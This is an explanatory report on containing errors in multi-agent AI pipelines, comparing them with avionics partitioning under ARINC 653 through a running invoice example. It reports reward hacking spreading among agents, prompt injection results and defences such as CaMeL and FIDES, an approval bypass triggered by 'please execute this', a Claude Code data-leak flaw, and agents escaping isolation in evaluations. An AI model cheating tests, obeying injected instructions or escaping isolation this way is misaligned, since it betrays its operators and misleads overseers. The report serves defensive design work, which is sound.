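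In the independent arrangement, three agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized one, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents, reviews their outputs and can send them back for up to five rounds. Kim and colleagues used the text agents produce during a run to estimate how much extra work results from failures of coordination. Their factor of 17 for independent agents therefore does not mean that these agents make 17 times as many mistakes as a single agent.

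They also define a simpler measure, the failure rate of a multi-agent system divided by that of a single agent, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the current version give similar values. Single agents completed 46.6 percent of tasks, independent agents 37.0 percent and centrally coordinated agents 46.3 percent, so independent agents failed about 1.18 times as often as single agents, and centrally coordinated agents about 1.01 times as often.

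There are other reasons not to treat 17.2, the factor for independent agents, as a rate of spread. These agents send each other no messages, so an error in one cannot reach another before the system combines their outputs. Kim and colleagues also calculated one factor for each arrangement of agents and applied it to every set of tasks. In their statistical model, the factor did not significantly predict success once they accounted for other features of coordination.

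Their count of factual errors is better evidence for containment. When an orchestrator or other agents cross-checked the work, factual errors fell by an average of 22.7 percent compared with a single agent. They fell by 31.4 percent on financial analysis, where the answers contain structured numbers that are easier to check. Errors rose by 4.6 percent among independent agents. Central coordination raised success on financial analysis by 80.8 percent relative to a single agent but halved it on a Minecraft planning task whose steps depend closely on one another.

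The two studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers, because their coordinators had different information. Kim and colleagues' orchestrator received findings from three workers and could compare them. Zhou and colleagues' Supervisor depended on evidence from one Worker, and the interceptor damaged the message carrying it. A coordinator can contain an error if it has something to compare the message with. Otherwise, the error can pass through it as it would through any other agent. Neither study tested a coordinator with several workers whose messages the experimenters had damaged, which would settle the matter more directly.

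In the invoice pipeline, making the Approver a supervisor would change little if the Reader remained its only source for the amount. Using three Readers would give the Approver amounts to compare, though all three might misread the same number format.

### When a way of behaving spreads

Besides false or missing information, a way of doing the task can also spread from agent to agent. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

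Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that expected the wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. Agents were instructed not to write code that singled out particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

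Only 7 percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Software automatically marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The cheating agents wrote their own code instead of copying their teammate's, which makes the spread hard to trace by searching for repeated text. Suppose the Matcher has to enter a delivery note number for each invoice. It cannot find the number for one invoice, so it invents one, and the harness accepts the entry. Later Matcher runs that read this record might also start inventing numbers, but each would be different, so a search for the first false number would not find them.

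In one experiment, cheating spread between agents even though a language model reviewed each submission before the next agent saw it. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated. The reviewer failed to contain the error because the next agent could still read the code and learn a method that passes the test, even if it knew from the rejection label that the method was forbidden.

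Agents cheated more when they saw that a cheat had been accepted than when they only saw the cheat. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Team agents who had an empty record and did not read that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Acceptance also weakened warnings from honest teammates. After a warning in the team chat, 82 percent of agents cheated if the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, compared with 20 percent if the record did not show whether it had been.

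Cheating also spread in larger groups. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the previous code of six neighbors, and planted one cheating agent in each network. Nothing in these networks carried an acceptance label. On the first problem, where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12 percent at the same point. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test also led some agents to cheat.

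Responses varied widely by model. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 96 percent of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated, as did 58 percent of those running gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna, and all used programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to other models or to other kinds of work, such as invoice processing.

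Starting a new context removed most of the effect of having seen an accepted cheat, even though the model was the same. When agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 percent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 percent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the corresponding figures were 39 and 32 percent. Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would work as well.

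## Partitioning in avionics and the ARINC 653 standard

Programs that share a processor can corrupt one another's work through its memory, devices and processor time, just as agents can through a shared record. Aircraft engineers faced this problem when they began moving flight functions from separate computers onto shared ones. They responded with partitioning, which divides a computer into partitions so that software in one cannot disturb software in another.

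### From separate computers to shared ones

In the older arrangement, called a federated architecture, the autopilot, the flight management system and the cockpit displays each have their own computer, usually with spare copies. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes fault containment as inherent in this design because the functions share so little. A fault in one function can reach another only through the data they exchange, and the designer of the receiving function can prepare for a faulty source.

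This protection required a lot of hardware. A large airliner of the time could carry as many as 50 processors for its major functions, each needing space, power, cooling and maintenance. One broken processor could still ground the aircraft, because a spare in one function could not replace a processor in another. The separation also made the aircraft harder to fly. Thrust and pitch affect each other, so the autothrottle, which controlled thrust, and the autopilot, which controlled pitch, tended to work against each other in turbulence.

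Integrated modular avionics (IMA) runs several functions on one computer system, which has its own internal spares. This saves hardware and lets functions coordinate, but it removes the natural barrier that separate computers put between functions. A faulty function could keep the processor busy, overwrite another function's memory or send commands to its actuators. According to Rushby, the Soviet probe Phobos 1 was lost because a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

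Partitioning is meant to control the extra hazard of running several functions on one processor, which is that a mistake in the design or programming of one function can affect the others. Such mistakes are design faults, the class of fault that a language model's misreadings most resemble. Partitioning does not protect a function from the failure of its processor, which could happen just as easily on a dedicated machine.

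### The Gold Standard

Rushby proposes a benchmark called the Gold Standard. Under this standard, a partitioned system should contain faults just as well as an idealized system would, where every partition has its own processor and peripherals and all messages between partitions travel on dedicated lines.

This benchmark suits the engineers who design or certify the shared platform. It is less useful to a team writing an autopilot, which cannot test its software on an imaginary machine. Rushby therefore offers an alternative, under which the behavior and performance of software in one partition "must be unaffected by the software in other partitions". The autopilot team can then test on the real platform with the other partitions empty and expect the same results once other suppliers have filled them.

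Flight functions rarely work alone. An autopilot needs the altitude from the air-data software and is supposed to behave differently when that number changes. Read literally, the alternative standard would forbid every such message. Rushby concludes that the standard needs a qualification that permits the effects of intended communication and excludes all others, but leaves the exact wording open. The original version avoids this problem because its idealized system includes lines for messages.

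Di Vito (1999), in *A Model of Cooperative Noninterference for Integrated Modular Avionics*, turns the comparison with separate computers into an equation. Let *c* be the list of commands that the shared machine executes, with the commands of all applications interleaved. T(*c*) is the trace, a record of every value those commands compute. P(…, *a*) is an operation that keeps only the entries belonging to application *a*. Partitioning holds if, for every application *a*,

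P(T(*c*), *a*) = T(P(*c*, *a*)).

The left side takes the results of *a* from a run of everything together, and the right side from a run of *a* alone. If the display software overwrites a memory cell that the autopilot reads, the autopilot computes different values in the joint run than it does alone, and the equation does not hold.

Di Vito used a theorem prover to show that the equation holds if at most one application has access to each memory location or device and every command respects that allocation. This proof covers applications that never communicate. For those that do, Di Vito found the strict requirement too strong and divided the problem into protecting the resources that applications can reach and protecting the data that the operating system holds while it carries messages between them. The model leaves out timing.

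### Separation in space

Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another partition's code or private data, and from commanding its private devices. The usual mechanism combines the processor with the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system:

1. The processor has two modes. Applications run in user mode, where they cannot execute certain instructions. Only the kernel runs in supervisor mode.
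2. The kernel fills in the tables of the memory management unit (MMU), a circuit that checks or translates every memory address a program uses.
3. If a program tries to write outside its partition's memory, the MMU blocks the access and the processor passes control to the kernel.
4. When one partition's turn ends, the kernel saves the contents of the processor's registers and loads the registers and memory tables of the next partition.

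The same tables can protect devices, because on most modern processors a program operates a device by reading and writing particular memory addresses. A device shared by several partitions is harder to protect, because one partition could send a command that makes it unusable for the others. Rushby recommends giving such a device to a separate partition that checks every request. The American probe Clementine had no such check. A software fault sent garbage over a shared bus, and a device on the bus executed it as a command to fire all the thrusters.

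Some devices bypass the MMU and write to memory directly. Designers can restrict them by cutting some of the wires that carry their memory addresses, or fixing the values on those wires, so that each device can reach only the memory of the partition that manages it.

Memory can also run out. *Robust Resource Partitioning Approach for ARINC 653 RTOS* (Cheptsov and Khoroshilov, 2023) points out that one program's request for memory should never cause another's to fail, a guarantee that few general-purpose operating systems give. In the paper's design, engineers fix every allocation and calculate the MMU's settings when they build the software, so the aircraft's computer doesn't have to calculate them. This leaves fewer possible states to verify, and on some processors the settings can be stored in read-only memory, where faulty software cannot alter them.

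All of this depends on the kernel and the MMU, which every partition shares. A separation kernel does little besides separate partitions and control the flow of information between them. Rushby introduced the idea in 1981 for computer security. Such a kernel should make one machine look like several isolated machines joined only by known communication lines, which is close to the later Gold Standard. It should be small because engineers have to verify all of it. In *Commercial Off-The-Shelf Real-Time Operating System and Architectural Considerations*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Krodel (2004) mentions a limit of 4,000 lines for the code that isolates partitions at the highest level of security certification.

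The memory management unit (MMU) can also fail. It can contain millions of transistors, and a cosmic ray that flips one bit in its tables could make one partition write systematically into another's memory. Rushby therefore suggests a fault-tolerant MMU or, ideally, memory-access limits wired permanently into the hardware.

### Separation in time

Temporal partitioning ensures that software in one partition cannot affect the service that another partition gets from shared resources. This service includes how fast a resource works, as well as when and for how long a partition can use it.

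The simplest method is a fixed, repeating schedule. Suppose each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, with windows of 40 milliseconds for an autopilot, 30 for a weather display and 20 for a fuel monitor, and 10 milliseconds left over. Before each window, the kernel sets a timer to interrupt the processor when the window ends. The table shows what happens if the weather display enters an endless loop.

| Time | Software running | What happens |
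|---|---|---|
| 0–40 ms | Autopilot | It finishes its work |
| 40–70 ms | Weather display | It enters an endless loop at 52 ms |
| 70 ms | Kernel | The timer interrupts the loop, and the kernel switches partitions |
| 70–90 ms | Fuel monitor | It starts on time and finishes its work |
| 90–100 ms | None | Spare time |
| 100–140 ms | Autopilot | The next cycle begins as usual |
| 140–170 ms | Weather display | The loop resumes, and the timer stops it again at 170 ms |

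The loop wastes 30 percent of the processor's time in every cycle, but that time belonged to the weather display anyway. Without the timer, the fuel monitor would never run again. (The switch itself takes a short time, which a real schedule has to include.)

Taking the processor away from a faulty partition does not always contain the fault. If the weather display had locked a shared device before it began to loop, the fuel monitor would start on time but might be unable to use that device. The kernel could break the lock, but the device might be in an inconsistent state. This is another reason to put shared devices behind a partition that manages them.

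Interrupts from devices can also break the schedule. If the weather radar interrupts the processor while the fuel monitor is running, even recording the event takes time from the fuel monitor, and a faulty radar could interrupt constantly. It is safer for each partition to check its own devices during its own window, and Krodel notes that ARINC 653 recommends this.

A fixed schedule makes communication slow. If the fuel monitor sends the weather display a request at 80 milliseconds, the display cannot process it before its next window opens at 140, and the fuel monitor cannot read the reply until 170. Partitions therefore send a message, keep running without waiting, and check for a reply in a later window. As a result, a partition stuck in a loop cannot block the partitions that have sent it requests.

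Engineers can instead have the processor run the most urgent task at each moment and enforce quotas on each partition. This handles unexpected events better but makes it harder to prove that every task will meet its deadline. Rushby cites the Mars Pathfinder mission of 1997, whose communications broke down because a low-priority task held up a more urgent one.

Both methods rely on a correct kernel. A design fault in the kernel of the Magellan spacecraft led to an endless loop that did nothing except reset the watchdog, the timer meant to detect such loops. Magellan recovered only because other components reset the computer.

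### What ARINC 653 provides

ARINC 653 is a standard for the interface between avionics applications and a partitioned operating system. According to *Beyond Source Compatibility* (Zaeske, Siegl and colleagues, 2026), work on it started in 1990 and its main part was released in 1997. The first of its six founding goals was that applications running side by side must not interfere with one another. Another was portability between operating systems from different vendors, though in practice a supplier moving an application has to recompile it and often change its source code.

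A system integrator, the company that assembles the applications on one computer, writes a configuration table before the aircraft flies. The table records each partition's memory, time windows, devices and permitted connections, and how the system should respond to errors.

A partition contains one or more processes. In Linux terms, an ARINC 653 partition corresponds to a process, and an ARINC 653 process to a thread. Partitions follow the fixed schedule, but within a partition's window the operating system runs the ready process with the highest priority. Processes in the same partition share memory, so one can overwrite another's data. A designer who needs to protect two programs from each other has to put them in different partitions.

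Partitions communicate through ports, which the configuration table joins into channels. A sampling port holds only the latest message, which suits a quantity such as altitude. Commands that must not be lost can go through a queuing port, which keeps messages in order until the receiver takes them. If a sender writes 20 messages a second and the receiver takes only 10, a queue with room for 30 fills in three seconds. The sender must then wait for space, up to a time limit it can set in advance.

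Before the operating system delivers a message, it checks that the table permits the connection. If the table does not permit it, the operating system rejects the message and logs an error. A checksum could not replace this check because, as Rushby explains for computers on a network, a faulty sender may put the wrong address on a message before it calculates the checksum, which will then be valid. Only a component with independent information about the permitted connections can detect the mistake.

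The latest message in a sampling port may also be too old to use. Rushby describes a proposal by Kopetz in which the sender attaches a time until which the value remains accurate, so the receiver doesn't need to know how quickly the value can change. For example, if an oil temperature can change by at most 1 percent of its range per second and the receiver needs it to within 0.5 percent, the value stays accurate enough for 500 milliseconds.

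Health monitoring deals with errors such as missed deadlines, stack overflows and attempts to access forbidden memory. The configuration table determines whether the system handles each error at the process, partition or whole-computer level. Within a partition, an error handler with the highest priority can stop the faulty process. A stronger response is to restart the partition or leave it idle. Krodel suggests that a simpler program in another partition could then take over to get the aircraft home.

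In the example schedule, the health monitor could log the weather display's missed deadline and restart the display's partition. Handling the error would use time from the weather display's own window, so the fuel monitor would still start at 70 milliseconds. Apart from problems an application reports about itself, the health monitor responds to errors that the hardware or operating system can recognize without knowing what the application is supposed to compute.

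### Software of different criticality on one machine

Aviation authorities require more evidence for software whose failure would do more harm. The DO-178B guidelines use five levels, from Level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe down to Level E. If programs share a computer without partitioning, a fault in the least critical one could make the most critical one fail, so all of them must meet the level required for the most critical.

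Partitioning lets developers certify each program at the level its function requires. A fuel monitor and a weather display can share a processor with an autopilot without needing Level A evidence themselves. Designers can also add optional features, such as continuous self-tests, that would otherwise be too expensive to certify. The partitioning software itself must be certified to at least the level of the most critical program it protects.

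Rushby advises partitioning even two Level A programs from each other, though he reports a suggestion that they need no barrier. His reasons are that it is much harder to show that software has no unintended effects than to show that it does its job, and that sharing resources creates paths between programs that nobody considered when certifying each one separately.

### Why compliance does not prove separation

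Krodel studied partitioned operating systems for the FAA and concluded that using a standard such as ARINC 653 "does not mean the RTOS [real-time operating system] is safe". The standard defines the services and their behavior but leaves much of the implementation open. For example, Cheptsov and Khoroshilov note that it does not specify how engineers should verify that partitions are isolated in memory.

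An operating system might pass the official conformity tests and still let one partition slow another down. SAE's *Avionics Application Software Standard Interface, Part 3A, Conformity Test Specifications* (2025) lists stimuli and expected responses over 599 pages, and passing shows only that the system responded correctly to those calls. Formal methods provide stronger evidence about the standard itself. *A comprehensive formal specification of ARINC 653 with conformity proof* (2024) expresses all 68 services in a language that a proof assistant can check, because the standard's informal text makes it hard to show that an operating system conforms. But a proof that covers the services doesn't cover everything the processor does to carry them out.

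Krodel gives an example involving the cache, a small, fast memory in the processor that holds recently used data and code. Four partitions each get a 25-millisecond window in a 100-millisecond cycle. During testing, the first three run small loops that barely use the cache, so most of the fourth's data is still there when its window starts, and it finishes on time. Later, the third partition switches to a mode that reads a lot of data, which pushes the fourth's data out of the cache. The fourth then has to fetch its data from slower memory and misses its deadline, even though the third stayed within its own memory and window.

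Each remedy has a drawback. Switching the cache off makes timing predictable but slows every partition. Emptying it between partitions takes time, and each partition then starts slowly. The integrator can also assume that nothing useful is ever in the cache and allow extra time in every window, which wastes a large share of each short window.

### Interference between processor cores

Processors with several cores make the problem worse because partitions can run at the same time. In 2012, Jean, Faura and colleagues warned in *Ensuring robust partitioning in multicore platforms for IMA systems* that conflicts between cores could impair partitioning on commercial processors. The cores usually share memory, some of the cache, and the internal connection that carries their requests. When two cores make a request at once, one has to wait, even if their programs never exchange data.

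Suppose the fuel monitor needs 15 of its 20 milliseconds when it runs alone. If a program on another core uses memory so heavily that the fuel monitor takes one and a half times as long, or 22.5 milliseconds, the timer will cut off the fuel monitor even though the other program caused the delay.

The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024) defines an interference channel as a platform property that can cause such effects. For the more critical systems, manufacturers who follow this guidance generally have to identify the channels that could affect their software and verify that their countermeasures work. Each partition must stay within its allotted time whether the other cores are idle or fully busy. The guidance assumes that software stays on the core it was assigned to at startup. It also excludes cores that run several streams of instructions at once, because regulators and industry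 do not yet know enough about certifying them. EASA, the European regulator, had already published its own objectives in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022).

### A wrong value through an authorized port

Better hardware would reduce interference, but it would not stop a partition from sending wrong values. Suppose the air-data software calculates an altitude of 12,000 feet when the aircraft is at 9,000, and writes it to its sampling port on time and in the correct format. The configuration table permits the connection, so the operating system delivers the message, and the autopilot starts to correct an altitude error that does not exist. The health monitor reports no fault because the air-data software has not touched another partition's memory or used another partition's time.

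This outcome also satisfies the Gold Standard, because in an aircraft with separate computers the same wrong number would have reached the autopilot over a dedicated line. Partitioning restores the protection that separate computers gave, which never included protecting a receiver from false data. In Kopetz's terms, partitioning provides fault containment but not error containment.

Rushby leaves sensor failures to the function that uses the sensor, since that function's designers are best placed to decide what to do. The autopilot could compare the altitude with a second source, for example, but the partitioning system does not supply such checks on values. The same limit would apply if the Reader and the Approver in the invoice pipeline ran in separate partitions, because the 48,000 euro figure would still reach the Approver unchanged.

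## Partitioning applied to agents that share models, memory and tools

An aircraft computer separates its partitions with a kernel and a memory management unit that applications cannot change. The closest counterpart in an agent pipeline is the harness, because it controls what text each model receives and executes every tool call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits outside it, as an operating system does with the programs it runs.

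Each partitioning mechanism has an agent version, but ordinary software can guarantee more for some than for others.

| On an aircraft computer | In an agent pipeline | What ordinary software can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Private memory | A separate context for each agent or call | Text outside a context cannot affect that call, but texts inside one context can all affect each other |
| Private devices | Credentials that open only certain tools | The tool rejects any request outside the permission |
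| Fixed schedule | Budgets for tokens, time and calls | An agent stops at its limit, but the others have no reserved capacity |
| Ports and channels | Typed messages over permitted links | The sender, receiver and format are right, but the content may be false |

### Limits in the prompt and limits in code

A developer could also try to set limits in the system prompt. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested this with three models from different families. The prompt told each model to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and the model then judged each of 150 cases five times. Together they permitted 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval and permitted every dangerous operation.

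Newer models resist manipulation better, but not completely. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition with 272,000 attempts at prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. All 13 leading models followed some of the hidden instructions, at rates between 0.5 and 8.5 percent.

Jing also built a gate in ordinary code. The agent submits a typed request, which names an operation from a fixed list and gives its arguments, and the gate approves or refuses it before a separate program carries it out. The full system also uses the operating system's sandbox, which restricts the files and devices a program can reach. Attacks succeeded in 98.3 percent of cases when the agent's commands ran directly, 30.8 percent with the gate but no sandbox, and 7.7 percent with the full system. The full system also refused 11.1 percent of legitimate tasks.

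In an early version of the gate, the approval covered the description of an action but not the file that would run, so an agent could get approval and then swap the file. A later version let agents reuse old approvals. Jing found both flaws by running attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

### Separate contexts for private memory

A model retains nothing between calls, so the harness controls all the text a call can use. If the Approver's context contains the shared record but not the invoice, text on the invoice can reach the Approver only through the record. This separation is as reliable as the code that builds the contexts. A fresh context removed most of the effect of an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, but it cannot remove a tendency that comes from the weights.

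A model processes the instructions, documents and tool results in its context as a single stream, and any part can change how it treats the rest. It has no equivalent of a memory management unit to isolate one part from another.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examines how OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw handle this. All four are general-purpose assistants that people run on their own computers and extend with add-ons called skills. The paper compares the model to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel, tools to system calls, and the context to memory.

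An operating system gives each program in a script its own memory, and the programs exchange results only through explicit channels. The four agents put the results of successive tool calls into one context without isolating them from later calls. A faulty or malicious tool can therefore influence every later call, for example by returning text that ends up in a shell command.

Pirch and colleagues then tried 16 attacks, allowing up to three attempts at each. All 16 worked against OpenClaw and 11 against NemoClaw. Seven worked against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, though four attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot. In all four agents, one user could extract data from another user's session. An attacker could even overwrite OpenClaw's own source code, and a harness that its agents can rewrite cannot enforce partitions as reliably as a kernel can.

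Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a scoped context, which contains only the data needed for that call and has explicit inputs and outputs. For example, if an agent has to copy a weather forecast into a spreadsheet, the call that writes the spreadsheet would receive the temperatures but not the rest of the weather site's text. The harness could also label each piece of text with its provenance, a record of where it came from and who has used it. The researchers consider this feasible, though none of the four agents does it.

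A scoped context can also leave out useful information. If the Matcher receives only the amount and the purchase order, it cannot see a note on the invoice explaining that the supplier has billed two orders together.

### Credentials for private devices

An aircraft's configuration table can assign a device to a single partition. Similarly, the harness in the invoice pipeline can accept payment requests only from the Approver. This limit holds whatever a model writes, because the bank rejects any request without a valid credential.

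It is safer if no agent holds the credential. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a privileged program on each computer keeps the credentials, checks every request against the agent's permissions, and operates the device itself. An agent that delegates a task can pass on only permissions it already has.

Broad tools weaken this protection. Permission to run shell commands, for example, covers reading files, contacting servers and much else. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in the coding agent Claude Code. The agent asked a human to approve many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it exempted one network utility. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent leak passwords and keys through that utility. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) attributes such gaps to a lack of layers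 in agentic systems. An ordinary computer can enforce a policy in its hardware, operating system, processes or network, whereas checks on tool calls alone can miss some of what a tool does.

Separate permissions also fail if agents share a resource that the designer overlooked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used shared infrastructure to get around their intended isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

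### Budgets for the fixed schedule

The system that Zhan and colleagues describe also ends any task that exceeds its deadline, quota or lease (a permission that expires). These limits work much like the timer that interrupts a looping partition, because they don't depend on the agent detecting that it is stuck.

However, a window in an aircraft's schedule also guarantees processor time to its partition, while a budget only limits how much an agent can use. Suppose a model provider accepts 100 calls a minute from the company, and the harness allows each of the three agents 50. The Reader and the Matcher can use the whole allowance and leave the Approver waiting. Limits of 40, 30 and 30 would prevent this, but the provider could still respond slowly to all three.

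A budget also detects only excessive use. The Reader can misread an invoice in a single cheap call.

### Typed messages for ports

The harness can deliver messages only between permitted agents and reject any that don't fit a schema, a description of the allowed fields and types. Some model interfaces prevent the model from producing output that doesn't fit the schema. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep information between requests, applies this constraint to a model that reads documents but has no tools, so the model must answer with a single object in the format the planner specified.

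A narrow type limits what an attacker can send through the channel. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers, through choices from a fixed list, to free text. A yes-or-no answer or an amount field has no room for a hidden instruction such as "send the purchase orders to this address", but either can still be wrong, as when the amount is given as 48000 instead of 4800.

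### How information-flow designs work

Agents still need to use untrusted material. An invoice pipeline, for example, has to read invoices. Information-flow control therefore labels data and restricts what the system can do with it and anything derived from it.

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its parts. If a user asked it to pay an invoice that matches a purchase order, it would work roughly as follows:

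1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the whole task. It never sees the invoice.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program opens the invoice, the interpreter stores the text in a variable that the planning model cannot read.
3. The program sends the text to a second model, which has no tools, and asks for the amount.
4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value depends on. Before each tool call, it checks a policy, which might forbid sending private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

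An invoice with a hidden instruction to email the purchase orders to a stranger might confuse the second model. But it cannot add an email step to the program, because the planning model finished the program before the invoice was opened. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The invoice can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, is more flexible. Its planner chooses one step at a time and can see some of the earlier results. Every piece of data has labels for who may read it and whether it is trusted. Combined data keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ana, Ben and Cem may read one file and Ben, Cem and Dana another, only Ben and Cem may read a summary of both. If either file is untrusted, so is the summary.

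When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's context, FIDES replaces the data with the name of a variable. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. It can also have a second model, which has no tools, answer a question about the contents. A policy may then let the planner see a yes-or-no answer, because one bit of untrusted information is unlikely to carry an attack.

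CaMeL's planner has to anticipate every situation before it sees any data, while the FIDES planner can react to trusted results. This difference matters most when the situation changes often. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. The agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 for tasks with ordinary tools, and roughly half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that never ran. The agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance that leading models reach without this protection.

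### Results and costs

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Costa and colleagues reported that 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, now an old model, and that FIDES with its policies stopped all of them. With no attacks present, FIDES completed 52.5 percent of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8 percent for the unprotected agent. Many of the failures were by design, because the tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file and the policy forbids making a payment after reading an untrusted file.

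In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. They also tested their own design, CapLite, which allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other value that determines what the action affects. The last column of the table shows the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

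| Design | Successful attacks in 13,935 runs | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL lost many tasks because the small models could not write working programs. One of them produced no runnable program in 68 percent of its runs. Stronger models lose fewer tasks. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving every agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

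CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026) measured 81.7 seconds per task on 200 AgentDojo cases, compared with 6.3 seconds without a defense. *AttriGuard* (2026) found delays ten to a hundred times those of an undefended agent. Newer designs may be more practical. *APPA* (2026) places the checks at the gateways agents use to reach their tools, and reports no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs, with 64 to 91 percent of tasks completed. The tasks were different, so these figures are not directly comparable with CaMeL's.

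Another drawback, called label creep, grows as agents exchange information. Once an agent has read sensitive data, all its output counts as sensitive, and so does the output of any agent that receives it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using five agents and tasks of 20 tool calls but no language models. An orchestrator picks up the labels of every message it relays. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the share of calls under a sensitive label was about 5 percentage points higher with an orchestrator than in an ideal layout. Linking agents directly or giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced label creep, but neither eliminated it.

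The invoice comes from outside the company, so the Reader's amount is untrusted, and label creep makes the record, the Matcher's finding and the Approver's context untrusted too. A strict rule against paying on untrusted information would block every payment, including correct ones. The designer therefore needs a procedure that can declare an amount trustworthy.

### When one agent calls another as a tool

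CaMeL protects a single agent, but Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this protection can fail in a team of agents, even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their example, an orchestrator called one agent to search a database and another to send messages. The user asked the system to message a colleague on Slack with a summary of job applicants. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

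The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the planted text as data, so their programs did not change. But the orchestrator then inserted the summary, which contained the planted text, into a written request to the messaging agent. That agent trusts its caller's requests, just as the first agent trusts the user's. Its planning model treated the planted text as part of the request and added the email to its program.

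Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any hierarchy of two or more agents where some tool returns untrusted data and users can ask agents to pass one tool's result to another, some request will put untrusted text into an agent's instructions.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries instructions, which the receiving planner reads, and the other carries data, which it cannot read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and provenance labels travel with the data. In tests of five models on 949 attacked tasks each, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the second channel lowered the success rate by a further 3.2 percentage points.

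The guarantee has two limits that affect the invoice pipeline. It covers only hierarchies in which each agent has one caller, and Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory to future work. The interpreter also misses some indirect influences. For example, a program might set an answer to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the invoice contains a certain word. If the word is missing, the interpreter may label the "no" as trusted even though it depended on the invoice.

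### The invoice pipeline with partitions

Suppose the company gives the Reader its own context, a small budget, an output format with fixed fields, and no access to the payment tool. A fraudulent supplier hides an instruction to send 20,000 euros to another account in an invoice. The Reader may follow the instruction, but the harness will block its request to pay. The Reader could still write the fraudster's account number in its output, so the harness should take the account number from the company's supplier list.

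None of this stops the 48,000, just as partitioning didn't stop the wrong altitude in the aircraft. The number's provenance label doesn't help either, because it correctly traces the number to the supplier's invoice.

Information-flow control has the same gap. Foerster and colleagues point out that separating the planner from untrusted data determines which actions can run, but not which values are passed to them. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model without tools can still return a wrong result. A policy could also require those values to be trusted, but it would then reject a correct amount of 4,800 from the invoice along with the wrong one.

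Fixing the plan in advance can make a wrong value harder to notice. In some of the maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues saw an agent return data for the wrong machine or period. The calling agent's program sometimes continued anyway, because the planner had written it before the data arrived.

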